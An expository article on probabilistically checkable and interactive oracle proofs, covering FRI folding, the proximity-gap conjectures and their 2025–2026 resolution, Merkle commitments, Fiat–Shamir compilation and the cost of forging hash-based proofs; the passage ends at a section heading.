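A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a single proof string that the verifier reads at a few random positions. By the PCP theorem, every problem in NP has such proofs, with a verifier that tosses O(log n) coins and reads a constant number of bits, where n is now the length of the claim. If the claim is true, some string always passes, and if it is false, every string fails with probability at least 1/2.

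Surprisingly, the verifier reads the same number of bits whether the proof has a thousand steps or a billion. The limit on coins keeps the proof string from becoming enormous. With c log₂ n coins there are only nᶜ outcomes, so the number of positions the verifier could ever read grows only like a power of n, and the prover can leave out the rest.

Researchers reached the theorem in stages, which Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner recount in *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (2016). Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy cut the number of bits the verifier reads to a power of log n, Arora and Safra to about the square root of log n, and Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy to a constant. A verifier that may toss polynomially many coins and read polynomially many bits can check claims in NEXP, a class well beyond NP whose true claims have proofs that may be exponentially long.

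### Letting the verifier speak between strings

The main weakness of a PCP is its length. Typically, the prover writes a main string and must also show that it has the right form, which takes a smaller proof for each part the verifier might examine. Each smaller proof can require still smaller ones. The verifier reads only a few of these proofs, but the prover has to write them all because it can't predict which ones the verifier will read.

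Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner observed that once the main string is fixed, the verifier can safely announce which part it wants to examine, and the prover then writes only that smaller proof. They called this model an interactive oracle proof, or IOP. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum independently introduced an equivalent model in 2016, which they called "probabilistically checkable interactive proofs".

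In round i of a k-round IOP, the verifier sends a message mᵢ, which the prover reads in full, and the prover replies with a proof string fᵢ. The verifier may read any positions of fᵢ it chooses, in that round or any later one. After round k, the verifier accepts or rejects. Completeness and soundness have the same meaning as for any interactive proof. The main measures of efficiency are the number of rounds, the total length of the proof strings, and the number of positions the verifier reads.

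A PCP is an IOP with one round and an empty first message from the verifier. An ordinary interactive proof is an IOP whose verifier reads everything. IOPs can prove exactly the claims in NEXP, the same as PCPs, so the extra rounds allow shorter proofs but don't extend what a verifier can check. *Short Interactive Oracle Proofs with Constant Query Complexity, via Composition and Sumcheck* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2016) gave three-round IOPs for deciding whether some input makes a given circuit output 1. The proof strings are only a constant factor longer than the circuit, and the verifier reads a constant number of bits. With the PCPs of that length known at the time, the verifier had to read more bits as the circuit grew. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2019) gave IOPs for a rich class of computations of size T, with proof strings of length proportional to T and a verifier whose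 running time grows only like a power of log T.

IOPs are also hard to avoid when building short proofs from a random oracle alone. The cryptographers Alessandro Chiesa and Eylon Yogev explained on the podcast Zero Knowledge that any such proof can be converted back into an IOP with similar parameters.

### FRI, a proximity test that folds the string in half

The most widely used proximity test is FRI, which Ben-Sasson, Bentov, Horesh and Riabzev published in 2018. It tests whether a string of n values comes from evaluating a polynomial of degree below k at points that come in pairs x and −x.

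1. Split f into its even and odd powers: f(X) = fₑ(X²) + X · fₒ(X²). Both parts have half as many coefficients as f.
2. The verifier sends a random number r. The prover combines the parts into f₁(Y) = fₑ(Y) + r · fₒ(Y) and writes out its values at the squares of the old points. Since x and −x have the same square, the new string is half as long.
3. The two parties repeat this with fresh random numbers until the polynomial should be a constant, which the prover sends as a single number.
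4. Only now does the verifier choose a random x. It reads f(x) and f(−x), computes what f₁(x²) should be, and compares the result with the second string. It follows the same path through all the later strings to the constant.

The formula for the comparison is

f₁(x²) = (f(x) + f(−x))/2 + r · (f(x) − f(−x))/(2x).

The first fraction is the even part and the second is the odd part. For example, f = 5 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³ modulo 97, with eight points, has even part 5 + 3Y and odd part 2 + 4Y.

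| Polynomial | Points | Next random number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2X + 3X² + 4X³ | ±1, ±22, ±33, ±47 | 10 |
| 25 + 43X | ±1, ±22 | 6 |
| 89 | ±1 | none |

If the verifier picks x = 1, it reads f(1) = 14 and f(−1) = 2. The even part is 8 and the odd part is 6, so 8 + 10 × 6 = 68, which matches the second string's value at 1. The verifier also reads the second string's value at −1, which is −18. The new even part is 25 and the new odd part is 43, so 25 + 6 × 43 = 283, which is 89 modulo 97, as the prover said.

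Suppose instead that the first string is far from every polynomial of degree below 4. For most values of r, the folded string is about as far from low degree as the original. The prover can fold honestly and still have a string far from low degree in the next round, or it can write a string closer to low degree that disagrees with the true folding at many positions, where step 4 is likely to catch it. It can't fold honestly in every round, since the last string has to be constant.

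For a string of 2²² positions and a polynomial of degree below 2²⁰, the protocol uses 20 foldings. The verifier reads 40 values along each path through the strings, so if it follows 128 paths, it reads at most 5,120 of the more than eight million values in all the strings.

The example also shows how much the rounds shorten the proof. After the first string, the prover writes only five more numbers. A single proof string would have to include a folding for every value of r that the verifier might choose, and a second folding of each of these for every possible second value. Modulo 97, that comes to 9,797 numbers, and in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements there would be too many to write down.

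### How many random numbers a liar can prepare for

For some values of r, folding can turn a string that is far from low-degree into a low-degree one. A dishonest prover can take any string u that is far from low-degree and use u as the even part and −u/5 as the odd part. If the verifier then draws r = 5, the combination is zero everywhere, which is a low-degree string. FRI is sound only if a prover cannot prepare for many values of r at once.

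Coding theorists call this guarantee a proximity gap. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) describes it as follows: either all combinations u + r·v of two strings are close to the code, or most are far from it. In the version that proof systems use, if more than some number A of values of r give a close combination, then u and v are both close to low-degree polynomials and agree with them on the same positions. If a liar's u and v do not meet this condition, a random r gives a close combination with probability at most A divided by the size of the field.

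The number of queries the verifier needs depends on what counts as "close". A string that differs from the nearest low-degree polynomial at a fraction δ of its positions passes t queries with probability (1 − δ)ᵗ. If the gap holds only up to some radius, the designer can't count on a δ larger than that radius, even when the string is farther from every low-degree polynomial. At rate 1/4, a target error of 2⁻¹²⁸ requires the following number of queries, ignoring small corrections.

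| How far the gap holds | δ | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Half the code's distance | 3/8 | 189 |
| The Johnson radius, 1 − √(k/n) | 1/2 | 128 |
| Capacity, 1 − k/n | 3/4 | 64 |

The gap cannot extend past capacity, because any string agrees with some polynomial of degree below k at any k positions the liar chooses. The Johnson radius is the distance within which every string has only a few low-degree polynomials nearby, and for years the gap was proven only up to that radius. Many designers assumed that it continues almost to capacity, which at rate 1/4 halves the number of queries needed. Queries account for most of a proof's size. A system that makes 64 queries has an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ if the assumption is right, but a proven error of only about 2⁻⁶⁴.

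### What happened to the conjectures in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, several groups disproved the conjecture in the forms researchers had stated. *Proximity Gaps*, a blog post by zkSecurity, a firm that audits such systems, reports that six related papers appeared within a week and confirms that designers had used the conjecture to set parameters.

*On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed of these results. For binary fields, where 1 + 1 = 0, it shows that some codes let a liar prepare for about n² values of r, others for about n³, and so on for every power, all at a fixed distance short of capacity. Below the Johnson radius, the paper lowers the proven upper bound on the number of these bad values from the order of n² to the order of n. With n = 2²⁰ and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, that reduces the bound on the chance of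 drawing a bad r from roughly 2⁻⁸⁸ to 2⁻¹⁰⁸.

*On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproves three conjectures behind FRI and its successors. One concerns list decoding, the question of how many low-degree polynomials can be close to a single string. A prover whose string is close to many polynomials has not settled on one, and Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues show how a liar might use that freedom. For one impossible claim, they construct a string F in which half of the values come from one polynomial, while the other half make B match a second polynomial at half of its positions. To stop this, the verifier can ask for the value of F at a random point outside the string, which forces the prover to answer from one polynomial near F. But if there are as many nearby polynomials as field elements, the liar can find one that suits the question with probability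 of order 1/n, however large the field is.

The conjecture seemed more likely to hold over prime fields, but for a while it was unclear whether it did. Kambiré's *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (April 2026) works out a sketch by Krachun and Kazanin, showing that for some codes the gap fails at a distance of order 1/log n below capacity. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck published their own account, *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, the same month.

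The positive answer for prime fields came in the autumn. Brakensiek, Chen, Putterman, Zhang and Zheng solved the list-decoding problem for fields of large characteristic, which include the large prime fields, and *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extended their method to proximity gaps. For any fixed margin below capacity, say 1%, and long enough strings, a liar can prepare for at most nᶜ values of r, where the exponent C depends on the margin but not on n. This is consistent with the April results, in which the margin shrinks as n grows. Harsha and colleagues, who wrote a simplified account of both proofs, report that AI tools helped to solve the two problems.

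The theorem is less useful to a designer than it might seem. Jeronimo makes no claim that the constants are practical, and with n = 2²⁰ an exponent of 7 would already give a bound of 2¹⁴⁰, more than the number of elements in a 128-bit field. The situation is worse for binary fields. *Superpolynomial Lists for Reed-Solomon Codes over Binary Extension Fields* (2026) shows that at every fixed rate, and at a fixed distance short of capacity, the number of polynomials near some strings grows faster than any power of n. *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dao, Kominers, Thaler and Zheng have ruled out a general proximity gap of the conjectured kind for some of these fields.

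Nearly all hash-based proofs in production rely on proximity gaps, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026). (SNARKs are short proofs that need no interaction. The foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, has offered a million-dollar prize for settling the conjectures.) The paper adds that these systems are designed for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ and that the guarantee "holds in full only if the conjectures do". The notes to another episode of Zero Knowledge describe results that "slightly degrade conjectural security". That seems fair for prime fields, where the known failures lie very close to capacity and can be avoided by staying slightly further from it. The gap between what designers assume and what anyone has proved with usable constants is much larger, and it existed before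 the disproofs.

A designer who wants a proven bound can stay below the Johnson radius and use more queries. The n bad values of r remain, and Chiesa and colleagues estimate that they can reduce the soundness of practical systems by 20 to 30 bits, which must be made up with a larger field or extra work for the prover. They propose that, when combining two strings, the verifier have the second multiplied by α + βx, which changes from position to position, instead of by one random number r. For n = 2²⁰, rate 1/4 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, this lowers the proven chance of an unlucky combination from 2⁻¹⁰⁸ to about 2⁻¹²².

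### Why the string must come before the questions

Everything so far assumes that the prover cannot change a string after learning where the verifier will look, and the tests are worthless without that condition. In the FRI example, suppose the second string has 68 at the point 1, and the prover has never written a first string. When asked for f(1), it can answer 0. When then asked for f(−1), it can calculate that 28 will pass, since 14 + 10 × (−14) is 68 modulo 97. It can answer every query this way, even though its answers don't come from any polynomial.

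The prover could send the whole string, but for long strings that alone may require too much communication. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced another approach, with two provers who cannot communicate once the questioning starts, like suspects interrogated in separate rooms. Suppose that a test reads m positions of a proof string and has soundness error ε.

1. The verifier tosses its coins and sends all m positions to the first prover, who returns m values.
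2. It picks one of these positions at random and sends only that one to the second prover.
3. It accepts if the first prover's values pass the test and the second prover's value matches.

The second prover sees only one position, so its answer can depend only on that position. Its answers to all possible questions therefore form a proof string fixed in advance. If the claim is false, this string fails the test with probability at least 1 − ε. When it does, the first prover must either give the string's values and fail, or change at least one of them. The verifier has sent a changed position to the second prover with probability at least 1/m, so it catches the provers with probability at least (1 − ε)/m in each round.

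With ε = 1/2 and m = 10, the chance of catching a false claim in one round is only 5%, but 270 rounds with fresh random coins bring the error below one in a million. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand.

Ben-Or and his co-authors showed that two provers can prove anything that more provers can. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser showed that questioning two provers is equivalent to questioning one prover alongside a fixed proof string. Babai, Fortnow and Lund then proved that two provers and a single round suffice for all of NEXP. One prover without a fixed string can prove only the claims in PSPACE.

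If the provers communicate, the second one learns the questions put to the first, and the guarantee no longer holds. The verifier may be unable to detect this from the answers. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner point out that such restrictions on provers can be hard to enforce in practice. With only one prover, the verifier can demand a hash-based commitment to the string before it asks anything. If it controls the machine the prover runs on, it can instead rewind the prover after each question, as Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*.

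## How a random oracle makes a false proof expensive

A prover can commit to a proof string of millions of values by sending one 256-bit hash. When the verifier later asks for one of the values, the prover sends it with a few hundred more bytes showing that it belongs to the committed string. Because the prover can't change the string after seeing the verifier's questions, the verifier needs neither a second prover nor control of the prover's machine.

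Hashing can also replace the verifier's random questions, so that the whole proof becomes a single message that anyone can check at any time. But a dishonest prover can then work out in private which questions a false proof would face, and keep changing the proof until it gets questions it can answer. The security of the proof depends on how many attempts that takes.

### The random oracle model

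A random oracle is a function drawn uniformly from all functions that map strings of any length to strings of λ bits. Nobody could store such a function, but its outputs can be generated on demand. For each new input, the oracle tosses λ coins and records the result, which it returns whenever that input is queried again. Yogev described it on Zero Knowledge as a function in the sky to which the prover and the verifier send their inputs.

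In the random oracle model, a cheating prover may send the oracle at most t inputs but can otherwise compute anything, including the factors of any number. Results in the model are therefore theorems with exact probabilities, and they don't rest on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard.

Green's *What is the Random Oracle Model and why should you care?* points out that in the model, every party, including the attacker, has to send its hashing out to a third party, so a security proof may look at everything the attacker hashes. This is odd, because a real attacker runs a function such as SHA-256 on its own machine and shows nobody the inputs. Block (2026), in the cryptography lecture slides *CS 594*, takes a proof in the model as evidence that an attack would have to exploit the particular hash function in use. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*,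 note that designers merely assume that the security carries over to real hash functions. That assumption can fail (see "When real hash functions fail to behave like random oracles").

### Committing to a string with a hash tree

To commit to a long string, the prover builds a Merkle tree by hashing every value in the string, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. This last hash, called the root, is the commitment.

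To reveal the sixth value in a string of eight, the prover sends it with three hashes: the fifth value's hash, the hash that covers the seventh and eighth values, and the hash that covers the first four. The verifier hashes the sixth value, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. The three hashes form the value's authentication path. For a string of 2²² values, the path has 22 hashes, or 704 bytes with λ = 256, while the string takes about 67 million bytes at 16 bytes per value.

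Suppose the prover could reveal two different values, a and b, for the same position. Both paths lead to the same root, so we can compare the two calculations from the top down. The outputs at the root agree. If the inputs that produced them differ, they are a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash. If the inputs agree, then the outputs one level down also agree, and we repeat the comparison there. The inputs at the bottom are a and b, which differ, so there must be a collision at some level.

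In the random oracle model, collisions are easy to count. After t hash calls there are t(t − 1)/2 pairs of outputs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−λ, so

Pr[the prover finds a collision] ≤ t²/2^λ.

With λ = 256, a prover needs around 2¹²⁸ oracle calls to have a good chance of finding two inputs with the same hash. Matching one particular hash is much harder, since the probability of success after t calls is only about t/2^λ.

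Consistent answers are not quite enough for the verifier, because the soundness of a PCP or an IOP (an interactive proof whose verifier reads only a few positions of the prover's messages) assumes that a whole string existed before the questions did. An observer who sees the prover's hash calls can reconstruct this string by looking up which input produced the root, then which inputs produced the two halves of that input, and so on down to the values. If no call produced one of the hashes on a branch, the prover could reveal a value at that position only by guessing a hash correctly, so the observer can put a zero there. Ben-Sasson and colleagues credit this procedure to Valiant and use it to turn any prover that cheats with hashes into one that cheats in the underlying IOP.

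### Kilian's argument

Kilian combined hash trees with PCPs in 1992. The prover's long proof string stays on its own machine, and the conversation has three messages.

1. The prover writes out the proof string, builds a Merkle tree over it, and sends the root.
2. The verifier sends random coins, which determine the positions it wants to read.
3. The prover sends the values at those positions, each with its authentication path.

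The verifier checks the paths and runs the PCP's test on the values. A prover with a false claim can pass only if its string happens to satisfy the test at the chosen positions, which has probability at most the PCP's soundness error, or if it finds a collision. Since a prover could in principle find a collision, the protocol is an argument rather than a proof.

Kilian's argument works without a random oracle, using a hash function for which nobody can find collisions. Yogev said on the podcast that he and his co-authors have weakened this requirement, so that it only has to be hard to find many inputs with the same hash. Nobody knows whether one-way functions, which are merely hard to invert, would be enough.

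The same idea works for an IOP, with one root for each of the prover's strings. *Interactive* versions inherit the IOP's ordinary soundness. According to *Quantum Rewinding for IOP-Based Succinct Arguments* (2024), researchers had only recently proved this inheritance against non-quantum computers.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

The verifier in Kilian's argument sends only random coins. Fiat and Shamir had proposed in 1986 that a prover could take such coins from a hash function. Whenever the verifier would send a message, the prover hashes the conversation so far and uses the output as that message. The prover then publishes the whole conversation, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that the verifier's messages are correct.

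This works because the prover has to choose its message before it can compute the next question. If it changes the message, the random oracle returns a new, unrelated question. The method requires public coins, so it does not work for the hidden-coin protocol for non-isomorphic graphs.

Micali applied the idea to Kilian's argument in 1994. The prover hashes the root to get the positions, then sends the root, the values at those positions and their paths as a one-message proof. In 2011, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, in *From Extractable Collision Resistance to Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments of Knowledge*, still named only one other candidate for such short one-message arguments for NP, which relied on an elaborate assumption tailored to one protocol.

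An IOP has several rounds, so a non-interactive version must also keep them in order. The compilation by Ben-Sasson and colleagues does this with a running hash σ. It uses two independent random oracles, h₁ and h₂, which one can get from a single oracle by prefixing the input with 1 or 2.

1. The prover computes σ₀ = h₂(x), where x is the claim.
2. In round i, it computes the verifier's message as h₁(x, σᵢ₋₁) and writes the string that the IOP's prover would send in reply.
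3. It builds a Merkle tree over the string, with root rtᵢ, and computes σᵢ = h₂(rtᵢ, σᵢ₋₁).
4. After the last round, k, it uses h₁(x, σₖ) to choose the positions that the verifier would read.
5. It publishes all the roots, σₖ, and the value and authentication path for each of those positions.

The verifier starts from x, recomputes every σ from the roots, derives the same questions, and checks the answers. Since each σ depends on the one before, changing an early string changes every later question. Fiat and Shamir's method is the special case for interactive proofs in which the verifier reads everything, and Micali's is the special case for IOPs with a single string.

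### Retrying in private

A live verifier gives a lying prover one chance per conversation. If the verifier's coins select a bad position, it detects the problem and rejects. Without a live verifier, the prover sees the questions before anyone else sees the proof. If they would expose the lie, the prover can change one value in its string, recompute the 22 or so hashes above that value, and get a new root and new questions. It can discard failed attempts without leaving any trace of them in the published proof.

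With a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, a liar should expect to succeed after about 2⁴⁰ attempts, even though each attempt has less than one chance in a trillion. A machine that computes a billion hashes per second makes 2⁴⁰ hash calls in 18 minutes, so even with 23 calls per attempt the attack takes about seven hours.

In a protocol with one round of questions, lowering the error enough makes a false proof take more attempts than anyone can carry out. With more rounds, a low overall error may still give no protection.

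A prover claims that two graphs G₁ and G₂ are isomorphic but doesn't want to reveal the isomorphism. In each round, the prover randomly renumbers the vertices of G₁ and sends the resulting graph H. The verifier tosses a public coin to pick G₁ or G₂, and the prover has to show a renumbering that turns the chosen graph into H. If the claim is false, H can match at most one of the two graphs, so the soundness error is 1/2 per round. After 128 rounds in sequence, it is 2⁻¹²⁸.

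Now the prover computes the coins by hashing the conversation. To cheat, it guesses that the first coin will select G₁, renumbers G₁ at random, and hashes the result. If the coin selects G₂ instead, it renumbers G₁ again and hashes the new result. This takes two attempts on average. The prover then does the same for each later round, without having to redo the earlier ones. All 128 rounds take about 256 attempts, and very rarely more than 320, so a laptop can finish in a fraction of a second.

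If the protocol instead runs its 128 rounds in parallel, the prover sends 128 graphs in one message and a single hash determines all the coins. Changing any graph changes every coin, so a lying prover has to get all 128 right at once, which takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. With a live verifier, both versions have the same error of 2⁻¹²⁸, so a designer cannot tell from that number alone which one is safe to hash.

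Starknet's *Explore the Full Security Analysis of STARK* gives a similar example. (Starknet is a blockchain network, and STARKs are hash-based proofs compiled from IOPs.) A 96-round protocol has an added flaw that makes the verifier accept anything if the first bit of its randomness is 0 in every round. The flaw adds only 2⁻⁹⁶ to the soundness error, but once hashes replace the verifier's randomness, a cheating prover can retry each round separately until the first bit is 0.

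### How much the number of rounds can cost

Ben-Sasson and colleagues model the attack as a game called state restoration. The prover talks to a live verifier but can return it to any earlier point in the conversation, after which the verifier continues with fresh random coins. The prover may play at most b rounds in total, including those played after returning to an earlier point. Ben-Sasson and colleagues prove that a prover working alone with hashes can do essentially no better than simulating this game.

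They also show that, for an IOP with k rounds and soundness error ε, the probability of winning the game is at most ε times the number of ways of choosing k + 1 of the b rounds. With ε = 2⁻¹²⁸ and b = 2⁴⁰, that bound is about 2⁻⁴⁹ for k = 1 and about 2⁻¹¹ for k = 2. For k = 3 it exceeds 1, so it gives no guarantee. Some IOPs are this weak, so no better bound can hold for all of them. Attema, Fehr and colleagues (2026) likewise describe a loss that in general grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

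Most useful protocols lose far less than this, but showing it requires looking at each round separately.

### Round-by-round soundness

A protocol has round-by-round soundness error ε_r if, for every false claim, there is a way to sort all partial conversations into "fooling" and "not fooling" that meets three conditions:

- Before anyone has sent a message, the conversation is not fooling.
- A complete conversation is fooling exactly when the verifier accepts it.
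- If the conversation so far is not fooling, then whatever the prover sends next, the verifier's next random message makes it fooling with probability at most ε_r.

The sorting has to exist so that we can define the point at which a cheating prover gets lucky, but nobody has to be able to carry it out in practice.

In the sum-check protocol, the prover defends a claim about a long sum one variable at a time. A conversation becomes fooling when the remaining claim is true. In the three-round example modulo 97, this has probability at most 1/97 in each round, so ε_r is 1/97, even though the error of the whole protocol can be as large as 3/97. In the sequential graph protocol, a liar who has passed 127 rounds passes the last one with probability 1/2. However we divide conversations into fooling and not fooling, some single coin toss must decide whether a conversation becomes fooling, so ε_r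 is 1/2.

The modulo-97 example also shows that a hashed sum-check gives little protection in a small field. The liar claimed a sum of 9 instead of 8. There are 97 lines whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9, and 96 of them meet the honest line at one point. The hash gives each line its own random point, which has a 1/97 chance of being the meeting point. A liar who tries all the lines has a 63% chance of success in the first round alone, and can try again in the two remaining rounds if that fails. In a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the same search would take about 2¹²⁸ hash calls.

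Canetti and colleagues introduced round-by-round soundness in 2019. Holmgren proved in *On Round-By-Round Soundness and State Restoration Attacks* (2019) that it is equivalent to soundness in the state-restoration game, so a designer can work with whichever is more convenient. Holmgren also observed that a hashed protocol can be secure in the random oracle model even if the interactive version has neither property.

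Someone still has to prove round-by-round soundness for each protocol. *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs* did this for FRI, the proximity test that folds a string in half, and for several related systems. Designers had already been hashing these systems, relying on an analysis of the interactive versions. The hashed versions turned out to be about as secure as the interactive ones had been proved to be. Starknet's engineers find it hard to think of an uncontrived protocol that is sound but not round-by-round sound. They did the analysis mainly because the exact error determines the parameters.

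### The cost of cheating

Suppose a prover has a false claim and makes t hash calls. As long as it finds no collision, every value of the running hash σ stands for exactly one partial conversation. Each call that produces a question therefore adds one fresh random message to one conversation. No conversation is fooling at the start, and each call produces a fooling one with probability at most ε_r, so the probability that any of the t calls does so is at most t·ε_r. If none does, the verifier rejects whatever the prover publishes.

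The other possibility is a collision, with probability at most about t²/2^λ. Up to constant factors,

Pr[the verifier accepts a false claim] ≤ t·ε_r + t²/2^λ.

In the exact theorem by Ben-Sasson and colleagues, the second term is 3(t² + 1)/2^λ. The number of rounds does not appear in the bound. The liar can retry any round in any order, but each attempt requires a hash call and succeeds with probability at most ε_r, whether the protocol has 20 rounds or 2,000.

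While the second term is small, a prover that wants to cheat with probability ε needs at least about

t ≈ ε/ε_r

hash calls. For example, let ε_r = 2⁻¹²⁸ and λ = 256. To cheat with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, the prover needs 2⁻⁴⁰/2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁸⁸ calls. The collision term is then 2¹⁷⁶/2²⁵⁶ = 2⁻⁸⁰, which is negligible.

| Hash calls t | Lucky questions, t·ε_r | Collisions, t²/2^λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁸ | 2⁻¹⁷⁶ |
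| 2⁸⁸ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ |
| 2¹²⁰ | 2⁻⁸ | 2⁻¹⁶ |
| 2¹²⁷ | 1/2 | 1/4 |

A million machines that each compute a billion hashes per second would take about 9,800 years to compute 2⁸⁸ hashes, and their chance of having found a false proof that the verifier accepts would still be less than one in a trillion.

The collision term grows with the square of t, so the hash has to be twice as long as the security level. If λ were 128 in this example, a prover could reach a collision probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ with only 2⁴⁴ calls, and the small ε_r would not help.

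Quantum computers change the first term. Don, Fehr and Majenz analyse the Fiat–Shamir transformation against provers that can query the oracle in superposition. For a single round of questions, the known loss against these provers grows with t² instead of t. If t·ε_r becomes t²·ε_r, the 2⁸⁸ calls in the example shrink to about 2⁴⁴, so a designer who wants to guard against such attackers needs a smaller ε_r.

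Engineers usually express this security in "bits", and Starknet distinguishes two meanings. In the common one, a system has 96 bits of security if t divided by the success probability is at least 2⁹⁶ for every t, so an attacker who makes 2⁸⁶ calls succeeds with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰. In the strict one, an attacker's success probability must be below 2⁻⁹⁶ even after 2⁹⁶ calls. The example above has 127 bits in the common sense, because the two terms are equal at t = 2¹²⁸ and adding them reduces the security by one bit. For 128 bits in the strict sense, it would need ε_r of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ and a hash of about 384 bits.

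### What "expensive to sustain a contradiction" means

If a prover's claim is false, its strings either break a rule of the computation somewhere or fail to match the claim. The random oracle forces the prover to make many hash calls to get such a claim accepted. For every false claim and every strategy, a prover that makes t hash calls succeeds with probability at most about t·ε_r + t²/2^λ. With the numbers above, each accepted false proof takes at least 2¹²⁷ hash calls on average.

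Only hash calls count as work here, and an honest prover does very little. In the FRI example, where the strings hold about eight million values in total, building the trees takes roughly 2²⁴ calls.

The same bound applies whether a prover changes the last digit of a result or makes up the whole result. Starknet counts an accepted proof of 1 + 1 = 3 as a successful attack like any other.

False proofs exist, as they do for any argument. There are far more than 2¹²⁸ ways to vary a long string, so some variations will lead to questions that miss the contradiction.

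A cheating prover has to search for a false proof only once. It can then copy the proof without further work, and every verifier who checks it will accept. Some of the work may also help it prove other false claims. Chiesa and Yogev point out in *Subquadratic SNARGs in the Random Oracle Model* that if a Merkle tree uses the same hash function everywhere, one collision between a leaf for 0 and a leaf for 1 lets the prover open every position of a binary string as either 0 or 1.

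### Security with and without a live verifier

With a live verifier, an error of about 2⁻⁴⁰ is usually enough. Guan and colleagues ran the experiments on their rewinding protocol at this level. A lying prover can't discard a failed attempt, because the verifier has seen it. A verifier that allowed 1,000 attempts would still accept a false claim with probability below one in a billion. At one attempt per second, 2⁴⁰ attempts would take nearly 35,000 years. Without a live verifier, designers aim for about 128 bits, because the number of attempts is limited only by how much hashing the prover can do.

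This difference affects proof length and field size. At rate 1/4, with a test that relies on catching strings that are wrong at half of their positions, a live verifier needs 40 queries and a hashed proof needs 128. Since queries make up most of the proof, the hashed version is roughly three times as long. The live verifier can also use a smaller field. A sum-check with 40 variables and degree 1 has an error of about 2⁻⁵⁹ in a field of 2⁶⁴ elements. That is small enough for a live conversation, but a prover working alone could break the hashed version with about 2⁶⁴ hash calls.

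A live verifier doesn't justify a 40-bit hash, though. If the prover commits with a known hash function, it can search for collisions for years before the conversation starts. To keep its chance of finding one below 2⁻⁴⁰ after 2⁸⁰ calls, λ has to be at least 200. The verifier can limit the search to the length of the conversation by choosing a fresh key for the hash function at the start. In Block's definition of collision resistance, the attacker also receives a random key before it has to produce a collision.

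An interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part, so a proof that thousands of strangers will check, such as one on a blockchain, has to meet the higher standard.

### How long the proofs are

For an IOP with k rounds, q queries and strings of total length p, the compiled proof by Ben-Sasson and colleagues has

(k + q(⌈log₂ p⌉ + 2) + 1) · λ bits.

Authentication paths make up nearly all of this. In the FRI example, with 5,120 queries to about 2²³ values and λ = 256, the formula gives about 4.1 megabytes. The verifier always reads f(x) and f(−x) together, so the prover can put both in one leaf and send one path for the two. The later strings are also shorter and have smaller trees. Accounting for both brings the paths down to about 0.94 megabytes. Paths in the same tree also share hashes near the root, so the prover can leave out many of the remaining hashes. Chiesa and Yogev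 put proofs in practice at tens to hundreds of kilobytes.

The length of a proof grows with the security it must provide. A proof is (t, ε)-secure if no prover that makes t hash calls can get a false claim accepted with probability above ε. In Micali's construction, the number of queries and the length of each hash both grow in proportion to log(t/ε), so the proof grows with the square of log(t/ε), ignoring smaller factors. For more than 25 years, every proof built from a random oracle alone had this quadratic length, and many researchers believed it was unavoidable.

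Shorter hashes would help, but they make Micali's construction insecure. A cheating prover can pick a root, compute the questions that follow from it, write a string that answers only those questions, and hope that the string's tree has that root. This works with probability about t/2^λ, so λ must be at least log₂(t/ε).

Chiesa and Yogev change the tree so that such a hit helps the prover less. The prover stops hashing a few levels below the root and publishes all the hashes at that level, about as many as there are queries. Hitting one of them by luck then gives the prover control of only a small block of the string. A random permutation of the string spreads the verifier's queries over all the blocks, and a separate random oracle for each point of the tree stops the prover from using one collision twice. A few collisions are no longer enough for a false proof, so the hashes can be short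 enough that a prover may well find a few. The proof's length grows with log(t/ε) · log t.

They compare the two constructions for an illustrative PCP with 2³⁰ positions.

| Hash calls t | Allowed probability ε | Micali | Chiesa and Yogev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁶⁴ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 180 KB | 131 KB |
| 2⁶⁴ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 346 KB | 188 KB |
| 2¹²⁸ | 2⁻⁶⁴ | 432 KB | 357 KB |
| 2¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 674 KB | 473 KB |

The best cited lower bound on proof length is of order log(t/ε). For the last row, log₂(t/ε) is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, so the proofs designers can build are still far longer than the bound requires. It is not known whether a random oracle alone allows proofs of order log(t/ε).

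Proofs can be much shorter if they use mathematical groups, such as those from elliptic curves, as well as hashing. Chiesa and Yogev put the shortest in practice at a few hundred bytes. A news item from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) announces a construction whose proofs consist of two group elements, though it is not yet efficient enough to use. It also reports that one element cannot be enough under natural restrictions on the verifier. The security of these proofs also depends on the group resisting attack. Chiesa said on Zero Knowledge that a large quantum computer would break the assumptions behind the elliptic-curve systems in use, whereas hash-based proofs lack the structure it would exploit.

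## When real hash functions fail to behave like random oracles

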